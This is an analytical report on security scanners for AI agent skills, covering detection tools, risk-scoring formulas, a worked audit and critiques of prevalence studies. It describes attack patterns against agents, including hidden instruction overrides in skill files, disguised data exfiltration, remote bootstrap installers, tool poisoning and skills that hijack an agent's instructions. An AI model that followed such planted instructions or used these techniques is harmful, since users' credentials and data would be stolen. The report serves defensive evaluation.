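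| How much the skill can do | Privilege escalation (3), excessive agency (4), tool misuse (3), rogue agent (2), MCP least privilege (4) | Code that uses an undeclared capability |
| Code and the movement of data | Data exfiltration (4), dangerous code (8), taint tracking (5), malware signatures (4) | A password that flows from a setting to a network request |
| Outside components | Supply chain (6) | A package name that resembles a popular one |
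| Deceptive descriptions | MCP tool poisoning (4) | Invisible characters in the metadata |

Taint tracking follows a piece of data through a program to see where it ends up. SkillSpector can also look up a skill's dependencies in OSV.dev, a public database of known flaws.

NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, a more recent guide, lists 68 patterns in 17 categories. Anyone quoting a SkillSpector result in a report should therefore name the version.

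SkillSpector labels its eight dangerous-code patterns AST1 to AST8, after the "abstract syntax tree" that a program builds when it analyses code. These labels look almost the same as OWASP's AST01 to AST10 but are unrelated. SkillSpector's AST3 means a script loads a module dynamically, while OWASP's AST03 means a skill has too much access, so an auditor who confuses the two would misclassify a finding.

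One rule, LP3, flags any skill that has detectable capabilities in its code but no permissions field. The published Agent Skills format has no field by that name, so an author could follow the format exactly and LP3 would still flag the skill.

SkillSpector's static rules produce the initial findings, and an optional second stage uses a language model to remove false alarms based on context. NVIDIA says the second stage raises precision, the share of findings that are correct, to about 87%. SkillSpector never runs the skill. It also can't read text in images or analyse compiled code, and it may miss patterns in languages other than English.

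SkillSpector calculates a skill's risk score by adding 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for each high one, 10 for each medium one and 5 for each low one. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A score of up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything above 50 means "do not install".

These rules are lenient toward skills without scripts. If the only finding is that a SKILL.md tells the agent to download and run a program from an unknown site, the finding is high-severity, so the skill scores 25 and gets "caution". A text-only skill with one critical finding scores 50, which is still "caution". NVIDIA's own guide is stricter and recommends blocking a release until every high or critical finding is fixed or formally accepted. The guide's rule seems better for skills, because one sentence can be the whole attack.

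NVIDIA's sample report doesn't follow the published arithmetic either. It lists two high-severity findings in a skill with a script, which should give (25 + 25) × 1.3 = 65, but the score shown is 78. One of the findings, sending data to an outside address, is rated only medium in the pattern list. Scoring it as medium would bring the total to 45.5 and change the recommendation from "do not install" to "caution". The sample may be left over from an earlier version, but anyone who sets a policy by score should still test the policy on a known skill first.

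### Cisco, skills.sh and OWASP's labels

Cisco also publishes an open-source skill scanner with several detection engines. *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners* reports that the scanner detects prompt injection, data exfiltration and malicious code patterns. It can generate a policy suited to the skills a company already uses, because a generic policy produces irrelevant findings. The drawback is that two companies using the scanner can then get different results for the same skill.

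skills.sh shows users results from outside scanners, such as Snyk's "Warn" on the Anthropic documentation skill, but unlike ClawHub, it doesn't merge them into a single verdict with an explanation.

NVIDIA's list gives SkillSpector's patterns their own codes, without OWASP codes. Koc and colleagues later matched the patterns to OWASP. They put tool poisoning, prompt injection and trigger abuse under goal hijacking and tool manipulation, and least-privilege findings, tool misuse and excessive agency under over-privilege. They say these aren't official OWASP labels. This is a sensible way to summarise a large dataset, but a vendor shouldn't present such a label as OWASP's view of a skill.

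### SkillProbe and the comparison with the description

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditor in which several AI agents examine a skill in three phases. The first phase, the Gatekeeper, runs separate checks for malicious code, dangerous dependencies and unreasonable permissions. A "BLOCK" from any one check blocks the skill. Under a scoring system, a serious finding can end up below the threshold because nothing else is wrong. The Gatekeeper's rule avoids this, but it also lets one false alarm block a legitimate skill.

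The second phase compares what a skill declares with what it does. One agent extracts the declared capabilities, D, from the documentation, and another extracts the implemented capabilities, C, from the code. Each capability is a pair of a resource and a level of access, such as "calendar, read". SkillProbe then assigns one of four classes:

- **Match:** D = C.
- **Over-declaration:** D ⊃ C, so the skill claims more capabilities than it uses.
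- **Under-declaration:** C ⊃ D, so the code has capabilities that the documentation doesn't mention.
- **Mixed:** D and C overlap, but each also contains something the other lacks.

This is probably the most direct way to turn AST03 and AST04 (Insecure Metadata) into a test, but none of the four definitions applies when D and C have nothing in common. A skill that claimed only to read the weather but whose code only read passwords would fit none of them, even though that is about the worst mismatch possible. Text-only skills also have no code, so if the definitions are taken literally, C is empty and every text-only skill that declares a capability has over-declared.

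The third phase looks for dangerous combinations of skills, which OWASP's lists don't clearly name. Guo and colleagues tag each skill with the risks in its output and the kinds of input that could make it dangerous, then match the tags using nine rules. One rule links sensitive data to a skill that sends data out, and should catch the earlier pair of skills that together published customer records. Matching tags takes far less work than testing every combination, because the work grows only with the number of skills times the number of rules. However, the rules can only find combinations somebody has thought of.

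Guo and colleagues used SkillProbe to audit the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. It approved 9.9% with no findings and another 59.8% with minor findings, and marked 30.4% as "Conditional", which generally means a person should review them. They claim in the abstract that over 90% failed rigorous auditing. That is true only if the skills with minor findings count as failures, and SkillProbe approved those. The verdicts also depend on the model SkillProbe uses. In a test on 20 skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 45% as Conditional, compared with 10% for Nex-N1, the model used for the full audit.

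Guo and colleagues present a network of 499 risky skills. According to the figure's caption, a line between two skills means that they share a type of risk. There are only nine types, so it is close to inevitable that all the skills will be connected. Guo and colleagues treat this as evidence that risks can cascade through the whole group, but a shared type of risk doesn't mean that one skill can pass anything harmful to another.

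### The structured pre-load audit

*Structured Security Auditing and Robustness Enhancement for Untrusted Agent Skills* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, April 2026) presents SkillGuard-Robust, an auditor that checks a skill before an agent loads it and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. The agent can load a benign skill automatically, but a suspicious one must be blocked or reviewed by a person. A malicious skill is one that shows explicit attack intent.

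The design began with experiments on simpler auditors. One of them got 61.9% of labels right when it read only SKILL.md, but it labelled none of the malicious packages as malicious. When it read the whole package, it got 80.3% right and found two thirds of the malicious packages. In another test, a language model flagged every risky package but couldn't tell attacks from doubtful skills, and labelled all the malicious packages "suspicious".

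SkillGuard-Robust first scores each file for signals such as concealment or external transfer, taking the file's role into account. It combines the files with this formula:

s_k = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − α_{rᵢ,k} · e_{i,k})

Here e_{i,k} is how strongly file i supports signal k, from 0 to 1, and α is a weight for that file's role. Two files with weighted support of 0.5 each give 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. Weak evidence spread over several files therefore produces a higher score than the 0.5 an auditor would get by using only the strongest file.

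Clear cases go straight to a decision. For uncertain ones, a language model reads selected passages and looks for three patterns:

- **Hidden override:** a secondary file contains instructions that take priority over the agent's intended behaviour.
- **Disguised transfer:** the skill sends data out under a name such as "backup" or "synchronisation".
- **Remote bootstrap:** the skill presents an outside program as a dependency or a setup step.

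The scanner labels a skill malicious if there is strong evidence of a hidden override. It gives the same verdict for a disguised transfer, unless the model's explanation points mainly to a remote bootstrap. It labels a skill suspicious if the only finding is a remote bootstrap.

Under that last rule, the auditor might well call most ClawHavoc skills suspicious, because they told users to install a helper program first, which is almost exactly Lv and colleagues' description of a remote bootstrap. The agent still wouldn't load them automatically, but a registry that removed only malicious skills would leave them up.

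On a test set of 404 packages, SkillGuard-Robust got 97.3% of labels right and found 98.3% of the malicious packages. It also gave the same label to an attack and a reworded copy of it 98.9% of the time. This consistency figure needs some caution because, in its last stage, SkillGuard-Robust can change an attack's label from suspicious to malicious if it has already labelled all the reworded copies malicious. The benchmark supplies those copies, but a registry normally receives one upload without known rewrites, so this stage would have no copies to compare.

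### SkillDetonate and running the skill

SkillDetonate runs a suspicious skill in a sandbox and records its system calls. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology developed it after finding that malicious skills could be disguised well enough to pass most of the scanners they tested. A disguised password stealer still has to read the passwords and send them somewhere, and both steps are visible to the operating system.

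Ordinary taint tracking stops working when data enters a language model, because nobody can follow one password through the model's calculations. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026), the paper on SkillDetonate, describes a workaround. When the skill tries to read a sensitive file, the sandbox returns a unique marker instead of the contents, so the real secret never reaches the agent. SkillDetonate then follows the marker through files, programs, network requests and the agent's own text. If the marker is about to go to an address that isn't on the trusted list, the skill has broken the confidentiality policy. An integrity policy covers what the skill may change.

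If a skill creates instructions during the test, SkillDetonate also feeds them back to the agent in the same session, so that later stages of an attack run too.

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that SkillDetonate caught 97% of synthetic attacks and 87% of real malicious skills, with false alarms on about 2% of harmless skills. The 87% figure is the better guide for a registry, because the researchers built the synthetic attacks themselves. SkillDetonate misses attacks mainly because the agent sometimes skips the harmful instruction during the test, which leaves no harmful behavior to detect.

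Because malicious skills are rare, even a 2% false-positive rate would mean that most flagged skills are harmless. If Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.16% applied to a registry of 67,000 skills, about 107 would be malicious. At SkillDetonate's rates, the registry would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 1,340 harmless skills. Reviewing the roughly 1,400 flagged skills by hand would be far less work than reviewing all 67,000, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to ban a publisher.

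Each test takes about two and a half minutes, so testing all of ClawHub would take one machine roughly 116 days, or 100 machines a little over a day. The machine time looks affordable, at least for new uploads, although Koc and colleagues call sandbox testing costly and hard to do at registry scale. Realistic accounts, files and tasks for each skill could be harder to supply than machine time.

### What goes into a risk score

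The standard way to score a software flaw is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a severity from 0 to 10. It has no input for how easily somebody could hijack an agent's instructions. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, therefore propose a separate Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS):

SARS = (2·IFR + 1.5·DG + 1.5·AI + 2·BR + 2·CA) / 2.7

Each input is a whole number from 0 to 3. The largest possible sum is 27, so dividing by 2.7 gives a scale from 0 to 10.

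| Input | Scores 0 if | Scores 3 if |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk (IFR) | No free text affects what the skill does | The user's text goes straight into the instructions |
| Data gravity (DG) | The data is public | The data includes health records, private keys or authentication secrets |
| Action irreversibility (AI) | The skill only reads | The skill deletes, sends, pays or publishes |
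| Blast radius (BR) | Harm stays with one user | Harm can reach outside systems or organisations |
| Chain amplification (CA) | Other skills add no danger | The skill greatly strengthens an attack that uses other skills |

A score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high, 4 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower is low.

Hossain and colleagues score a skill that deletes emails at the user's request. It gets IFR 3, DG 2, AI 3, BR 1 and CA 2, which gives 19.5 / 2.7 = 7.2, a high rating. The skill is not malicious. The score describes how much could go wrong, so it is closer to an advisory than a verdict.

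All five inputs are judgements by a language model that reads the skill without running it. If the model had given the email skill a 1 for chain amplification, the score would have been 6.5, or medium. On the same set of 100 labelled skills, the average SARS was 1.74 with one model as judge and 5.57 with another. The rubric is also ambiguous, because "credentials" score 2 for data gravity and "authentication secrets" score 3, although a password is both.

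Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a judgement too, but argue that the ranking barely depends on them. They give two examples in which equal weights hardly change the score. A skill that always sends everything in its user's cryptocurrency wallet to one fixed address is a counterexample. It could get 3 for data gravity, 3 for irreversibility and 0 for the rest, because it takes no free text, harms one person and needs no other skill. Its SARS would be 9 / 2.7 = 3.3, which is low. A registry that used SARS alone to decide what to block would let this skill through.

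Hossain and colleagues also report a CVSS score for each skill. The language model chooses the inputs, and the standard CVSS function calculates the score. The skill windows-control, which operates a Windows desktop, received the maximum of 10.0. One of its inputs was that attackers are actively exploiting the flaw, but the model reads only the skill's files, which can't establish this. The standard arithmetic makes the score look precise, even though there is no visible evidence for that input.

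Their detection results have a similar problem. They report that their method caught all 78 malicious skills in a test and raised no false alarms on 22 harmless ones, but the results table gives a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS, on the premise that an agent multiplies the harm an ordinary flaw can do. Spektion, a security company, lists four components: the CVSS base score of a published flaw, an Agentic AI Risk Score, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The Agentic AI Risk Score is based on ten amplification factors, and Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* names autonomy, memory and interaction between agents among them. Huang (2026) reports in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* that version 0.8 came out in March 2026.

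AIVSS depends on judgement much as SARS does, because assessors have to rate each amplification factor against a rubric. It is also awkward to apply to most skills. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, but a hostile sentence in a SKILL.md usually has no entry in a public vulnerability database, so someone would have to invent a score for it first.

OWASP's warning about ordinal scales also applies to SARS. These scales rank things but don't measure the distance between them. In SARS, spreading the harm from one user to a small team adds as much to the score as spreading it from one platform to other organisations. Nobody has shown that these steps are equal, so a score of 8 doesn't mean a skill is twice as dangerous as one that scores 4.

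### A worked audit

Minute Taker is an invented skill that turns meeting transcripts into minutes and posts them to a team's chat channel. It has a SKILL.md and a Python script.

According to its description, the skill reads a folder of transcripts and contacts the chat service. It requests permission to run Python and to use the team's chat token, which is stored in an environment variable, a setting that programs can read. All of this fits the skill's purpose.

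The auditor then runs the skill in a sandbox with a made-up transcript and a decoy cloud password among the environment variables. The skill posts the minutes and does nothing else. On the second run, the auditor enters a channel that doesn't exist. The script fails and sends its author's server a crash report containing every environment variable, including the decoy password.

| Check | Finding |
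|---|---|
| Malware reputation | None, because the script and the server are new |
| Static rules | The script collects environment variables (high) and sends credentials over the network (critical); it has no permissions field (medium); a dependency has no fixed version (low) |
| Language model | The description doesn't mention crash reports (medium) |
| Sandbox, ordinary run | None |
| Sandbox, forced error | The decoy password goes to an undeclared server |

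Under SkillSpector's point system, the static and language model findings add up to 25 + 50 + 10 + 5 + 10 = 100, and the script raises this by 30% to 130, above the maximum of 100. The first two findings concern the same few lines of code, so the leak counts twice. If it counted once, as critical, the score would be 97.5 and the recommendation would still be "do not install".

The SARS is less clear. Reasonable scores are 2 for instruction fidelity, 3 for irreversibility and 2 for chain amplification. Data gravity could be 2 or 3 because of the overlap in the rubric. Blast radius could be 1 if the judge counts only the team, or 3 if it counts the outside systems that the password opens. The result is anywhere from 6.5 (medium) to 8.5 (high).

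The right OWASP category depends on the author's intent, which the audit can't establish. If the crash report is a careless debugging feature, the category is AST03, because the script reads every environment variable when it needs only one. If the author wants the passwords, the category is AST01 (Malicious Skills). AST04 applies in both cases because the description doesn't mention the transfer.

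The verdict varies for the same reason. ClawScan might label Minute Taker suspicious, as it did the Roku controller with undisclosed functions. Lv and colleagues' rules could classify it as malicious, since it sends data out under a harmless name. SkillProbe would record an under-declaration. A user should refuse version 1.0.0 under any of these labels, but the label could determine whether the skill's author gets a bug report or a ban. "Suspicious" seems fairer on this evidence, if the verdict also describes the leak plainly.

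If the author removes the crash report and pins the dependency's version, SkillSpector's static rules could still report that the script sends a credential over the network, because it has to send the chat token to the chat service. Together with the missing permissions field, that finding would give the corrected skill a score of (50 + 10) × 1.3 = 78, or "do not install". If the optional language model classified the token's use as legitimate and removed the finding, the score would fall to 13, or "safe". The auditor should also repeat the forced error on the new version, since the old version's problem did not show up in an ordinary run.

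## How accurate the verdicts are

Published figures for the share of skills with something wrong range from 0.16% to 46.8%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what researchers or registries counted, and much of the rest from their choice of scanner. People have examined only a small fraction of published skills by hand, so there is better evidence on how often scanners agree than on how often they are right.

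### Vulnerable, over-privileged, suspicious and malicious skills

A skill that backs up a user's notes is vulnerable if it installs the newest version of a software package without checking it, because an attacker who took over the package could then reach the skill's users. It is over-privileged if it can read the whole disk but needs only the notes folder. It is suspicious if it uploads the notes to a server that its description doesn't mention, though there may be an innocent reason. It is malicious if its author built it to steal the notes.

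Reviewers can usually confirm from a skill's files that it is vulnerable or has excessive access. Whether it is malicious also depends on the author's intent, so researchers look for signs of that intent, such as the skill sending decoy passwords to an outside address during a test. Many more skills are vulnerable than malicious, so mistaking one count for the other can make a report wrong by a factor of ten or more.

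Figures for over-privilege are hard to interpret. SkillSpector reported a least-privilege problem in 9,641 (14.3%) of the 67,453 ClawHub skills that Koc and colleagues studied, but ClawScan rated almost half of the flagged skills clean. Some of the findings may only mean that the skill's author left out the permissions field that SkillSpector expects.

### What three prevalence studies counted

*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes Snyk's ToxicSkills study, which covered skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. *Agent Skills in the Wild* covers two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the same two registries for skills that demonstrably did harm. Their paper, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, is the study with 157 confirmed cases that OWASP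 cites.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicSkills | 3,984 | Skills with any security flaw | 1,467 | 36.82% |
| ToxicSkills | 3,984 | Skills with a critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| ToxicSkills | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76 | 1.9% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Skills with any of 14 risky patterns | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Skills with a high-severity pattern | 1,619 | 5.2% |
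| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Skills with confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 | 0.16% |

(The 1.9% assumes one payload per skill.)

The 36.82% includes fairly minor problems. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives hard-coded API keys and insecure credential handling as examples. A key carelessly left in a file is a flaw, but it isn't malware. Yet Snyk (2026) announced the study under a headline that refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", which is the number of skills with any flaw, whereas the number of confirmed malicious payloads is 76.

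The same headline puts prompt injection at 36%, while *Agent Skills in the Wild* found it in 0.7% of skills. A difference between registries seems unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap. The 36% may be the figure for all flaws, or Snyk may define prompt injection much more broadly.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* divides its headline figure of 26.1% into 5.2% of skills with a high-severity pattern, 8.1% with nothing worse than a medium-severity one, and 12.8% with only low-severity patterns, such as dependencies without fixed versions. The paper warns that the total includes both malice and negligence, and should be read as the share of skills that warrant a review.

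The researchers describe the high-severity group as likely malicious, which is probably too strong. Each pattern has a fixed severity, so collecting environment variables counts as high severity whatever the skill's purpose. When the researchers examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. Their scanner also flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills. They reviewed 60 of those by hand, and about two thirds behaved like legitimate security tools.

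The researchers tested the scanner on 200 skills that two people had labelled, 63 of them vulnerable. It raised eight false alarms and missed eleven vulnerable skills. A standard formula corrects a measured rate for both kinds of error:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The scanner finds 82.5% of vulnerable skills (its sensitivity) and passes 94.2% of sound ones (its specificity). Correcting the measured rate of 26.1% for these errors gives (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 26.5%. The rate hardly changes because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. After allowing for other uncertainty, such as the language model's varying answers to the same question, the researchers put the true rate between 23% and 30%.

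The most useful comparison is between *Agent Skills in the Wild* and Liu and colleagues, because they used the same registries a month apart and their teams shared several members. *Agent Skills in the Wild* labelled 5.2% of skills as likely malicious, counting a suspicious pattern as enough evidence. Liu and colleagues required harmful behaviour in a test and the agreement of two reviewers, and confirmed 0.16% as malicious, about a thirtieth of the other rate. The collections differ in size, but the main reason for the gap is almost certainly the standard of proof.

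The gap between Liu and colleagues' 0.16% and Snyk's 1.9% is harder to explain. Snyk published its results on 5 February 2026, within days of the ClawHavoc uploads, and its sample included ClawHub. The registries Liu and colleagues used mostly index skills on GitHub, so the two studies may have examined places with different amounts of malware. The rates also go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues later repeated their count of available skills and found 12.6 times as many as in January.

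### How firm the 157 cases are

Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 candidate skills in sandboxes, and 762 did something that warranted review, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers independently reviewed each of these and counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. They dismissed 605, most of them harmless tools with security-related functions, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

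This procedure is demanding, so most of the 157 skills are probably malicious. The registries' removal of all of them also suggests this. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation, but the registries acted on evidence the researchers had sent them, and a cautious registry might remove a skill on a credible report alone.

Their figure of 99.6% precision is less convincing. They chose the harmless test skills from those that had already passed the static checks, so the test largely left out the tools that cause most false alarms. They also replaced 12 harmless skills that the reviewers disagreed about, which removed some of the hardest cases. The arithmetic is also wrong. An average of 0.6 false alarms per round over five rounds makes three in total, and with at most 150 correct detections, the precision would be about 98%.

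Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. They reviewed a sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious, and 1.9% of the sample were attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. If the same share held for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 78 more malicious skills, for a total of 235 and a rate of 0.24%.

A further 93.2% of the sample contained "dormant triggers", which did not activate during the 60-second test. The paper doesn't establish how many of these were malicious. If all of them were, the rate would be about 4.2%. That seems very unlikely, since ordinary programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions, but it shows how much uncertainty the length of the test creates. Neither estimate includes the 94,093 skills that never reached the sandbox.

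The 157 cases are also a lopsided test set for other scanners. One publisher produced 85 of them (54.1%) from a template, with 26 identical lines in every skill. A program that searched for one of those lines would find more than half of the known malicious skills, even if it could not recognise any other attack.

Liu and colleagues also found two largely separate kinds of malicious skill. The 110 Data Thieves download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials, while the 16 Agent Hijackers override the agent's instructions. A scanner could miss every hijacker and still find 90% of the set, so Liu and colleagues recommend reporting results for each kind separately. The mix varies between collections. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorts 82 hidden malicious skills by the attacker's main goal, and 34 are malicious installers.

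### How far ClawHub's scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compare the three scanners that ClawHub runs on the same skills. They count a skill as flagged when a scanner returns "suspicious" or "malicious", and they avoid estimating how many skills are malicious.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.22% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.33% |
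| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.70% |
| Static rules only | 805 | 1.19% |
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,043 | 4.51% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 | 4.18% |
| VirusTotal and static rules | 118 | 0.17% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

They measure the overlap between two scanners with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of skills that both scanners flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged:

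J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The static rules and SkillSpector both flagged 3,511 skills, which are the 3,043 in their shared row plus the 468 that all three scanners flagged. The static rules flagged 4,434 skills in total and SkillSpector flagged 32,856. Adding those totals counts the shared skills twice, so at least one of the two flagged 4,434 + 32,856 − 3,511 = 33,779 skills. The index is 3,511 / 33,779 = 10.4%, the highest of any pair.

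The Jaccard index is low partly because SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, while the static rules flagged far fewer. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static rules did, the index would have been only 4,434 / 32,856 = 13.5%. The table gives the maximum possible index for each pair.

| Pair | Skills that both flagged | Jaccard index | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% |
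| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| VirusTotal and static rules | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged. VirusTotal, however, rarely flagged the same skills as the static rules, even though the two flagged similar numbers and could have overlapped almost completely.

Koc and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their values run from 0.045 to 0.082, which they describe as slight agreement. The totals also limit how high kappa can go for each pair. The static rules and SkillSpector scored 0.082 out of a possible 0.14, and VirusTotal and the static rules scored 0.054 out of a possible 0.91.

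The same caution applies to another of their main results, that 81.9% of the skills with any flag were flagged by only one scanner. SkillSpector alone accounts for 91% of those single flags. Given how many skills each scanner flagged, the figure would have been about 71% even if the scanners had overlapped as much as possible, so it mostly reflects how freely SkillSpector gives advisories. The result for all three scanners, 0.69%, is more informative because it could have been as high as 6.6%.

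None of this undermines their advice against relying on one scanner. The tools look for different things, so their findings would probably overlap little even if each did its own job perfectly. For the same reason, readers can't tell from the overlap which scanner is wrong about a particular skill.

### Opposite profiles for suspicious and malicious verdicts

The scanners' results vary greatly with ClawScan's final verdict. The table gives the percentage of skills under each verdict that each scanner flagged.

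| Verdict | SkillSpector | VirusTotal | Static rules | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32.7% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 75.3% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 6.8% | 72.8% | 12.6% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal showed the opposite pattern, doing better on malicious skills than on suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues say this is because malware is usually in bundled code, and ClawHub uses SkillSpector mainly to check text.

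This is a reasonable explanation, but SkillSpector did worse on malicious skills than its focus on text would suggest. It flagged clean skills almost five times as often as malicious ones. Of the 34,597 skills without a flag, 192 were malicious, compared with 14 of the 32,856 with one, so a user who took the absence of a flag as a sign of safety would be choosing from the group with more malicious skills. Missing results could explain part of this, because Koc and colleagues treat a failed or missing scan as no flag. The 1,247 skills with no usable SkillSpector result could include all 192 of the unflagged malicious ones.

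SkillSpector is better at separating clean skills from suspicious ones, particularly by score. Suspicious skills average 59.3, which is "do not install" on its scale, but clean skills average 22.1, which is still "caution".

VirusTotal's flags don't prove that a skill is malicious either. Of the 5,225 skills it flagged, ClawScan judged 150 malicious (2.9%) and 1,847 clean (35%). Either VirusTotal raised many false alarms or ClawScan cleared some skills it shouldn't have, and the dataset doesn't show which.

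ClawScan's verdicts are automated labels. Koc and colleagues call them a "silver standard" and warn against treating them as the truth. The verdicts aren't independent of the scanners, because ClawScan takes their results as input. If ClawScan tended to follow VirusTotal's results, VirusTotal would match the malicious verdicts fairly well even if it were often wrong. The counts of overlap between scanners don't have this problem, because they don't use the verdicts.

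Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose project runs ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They conclude that a registry needs several layers of checks, and both organisations have already built such layers. The researchers did publish their data, so others can check the counts, and the totals add up. Having an outside team label a few hundred of the disputed skills by hand would be more informative than another comparison of scanners. Koc and colleagues also suggest this as the next step.

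### Registries that flag 6% and registries that flag 46.8%

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. The registries' own checks flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers often call all of these skills malicious, but the ClawHub figure, at least, includes skills that the registry labels only as suspicious.

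Holzbauer and colleagues tested skills from ClawHub and skills.sh with the same tools and found a higher share of flagged skills on ClawHub, but the gap was smaller than in the registries' own figures. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh, while the researchers' own analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. In the registries' own figures, ClawHub's rate is twice that of skills.sh, but the two registries use different scanners, which may explain part of the difference.

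The share of skills flagged in one registry can also change a lot in a few months. VirusTotal failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills with a result in Holzbauer and colleagues' data, from about March 2026, and flagged 8.0% in Koc and colleagues' data from 31 May. The number of flagged skills rose only from 4,421 to 5,225 while the registry roughly quadrupled. The new skills may mostly have been plain text, which gives antivirus engines little to find. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, or about 7,400, and Koc and colleagues found code files in about 6,800 of a much larger total. The two teams may also have counted scripts and failures differently.

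On skills.sh, 27,111 skills had results from five scanners: Snyk, Socket, Agent Trust Hub, Cisco and the GPT-5.3 analysis. The share of skills counted as bad depends almost entirely on how many scanners have to agree.

| Scanners that must flag a skill | Skills that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least two | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least four | 201 | 0.7% |
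| All five | 33 | 0.12% |

This result supports Koc and colleagues' finding of low agreement, and it comes from different tools, a different registry and a team that has no scanner to sell. But it has the same weakness, because some scanners flag far more skills than others. The GPT-5.3 analysis flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco flagged, while Cisco flagged only 10.2% of those that GPT-5.3 flagged. If both percentages are right, GPT-5.3 flagged about three times as many skills as Cisco.

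Counting by repository raises the rate again. On skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 19.3% of skills, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill, as did 61.4% of those with more than 1,000 installs. A repository with several skills has several chances of a false alarm. If each skill independently has a 19.3% chance of being flagged, a repository with three skills has a 1 − 0.807³ = 47% chance of at least one flag. For a user with 20 installed skills, the chance would be almost 99%, and people soon learn to dismiss a warning that nearly everyone receives.

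### What repository context adds

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raise many false alarms because they examine a skill without the project that it belongs to. A skill that restarts servers looks alarming alone, but less so inside a well-documented project for managing servers. They tested this in several steps:

1. They selected skills that Cisco's scanner rated high or critical and that GPT-5.3 also scored above 3 out of 5 for risk. This produced 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository.
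2. They drew 3,000 pairs at random and managed to download the repositories for 2,887.
3. A language model read parts of SKILL.md, the repository's README and up to three other files. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the repository looked malicious.
4. They combined this with the repository's age, size, activity and popularity into a score.

Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs, or 0.52%, were in repositories that the model classified as suspicious and that weren't security tools. This figure applies only to a sample of skills that two scanners had already flagged, though the abstract could leave readers thinking that 0.52% of all skills are malicious. If it held for all 8,153 pairs, about 42 would remain, but that number wouldn't give a rate for the 238,180 skills, because the method misses any malicious skill that either scanner passed.

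It also leaves out ClawHub, which hosts its skills directly and so has no GitHub repository to compare them with. The method has therefore never been tested on ClawHavoc, the best-known attack on a skill registry, which took place on ClawHub. The 0.52% is not enough to conclude that ClawHub's 46.8% consists of false alarms.

A more basic problem is that the model judged the repository, and a repository that looks harmless can contain a malicious skill. An attacker who publishes a repository also writes its README and can easily make it fit the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues did not report how many known malicious skills their method would catch, so the 0.52% could reflect many false alarms by the scanners, many misses by their method, or both.

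Their manual check is too small to decide between these. Two researchers looked at 18 repositories from the flagged set and considered all of them benign. Even so, up to 15% of the flagged set could be malicious, at the 95% confidence level.

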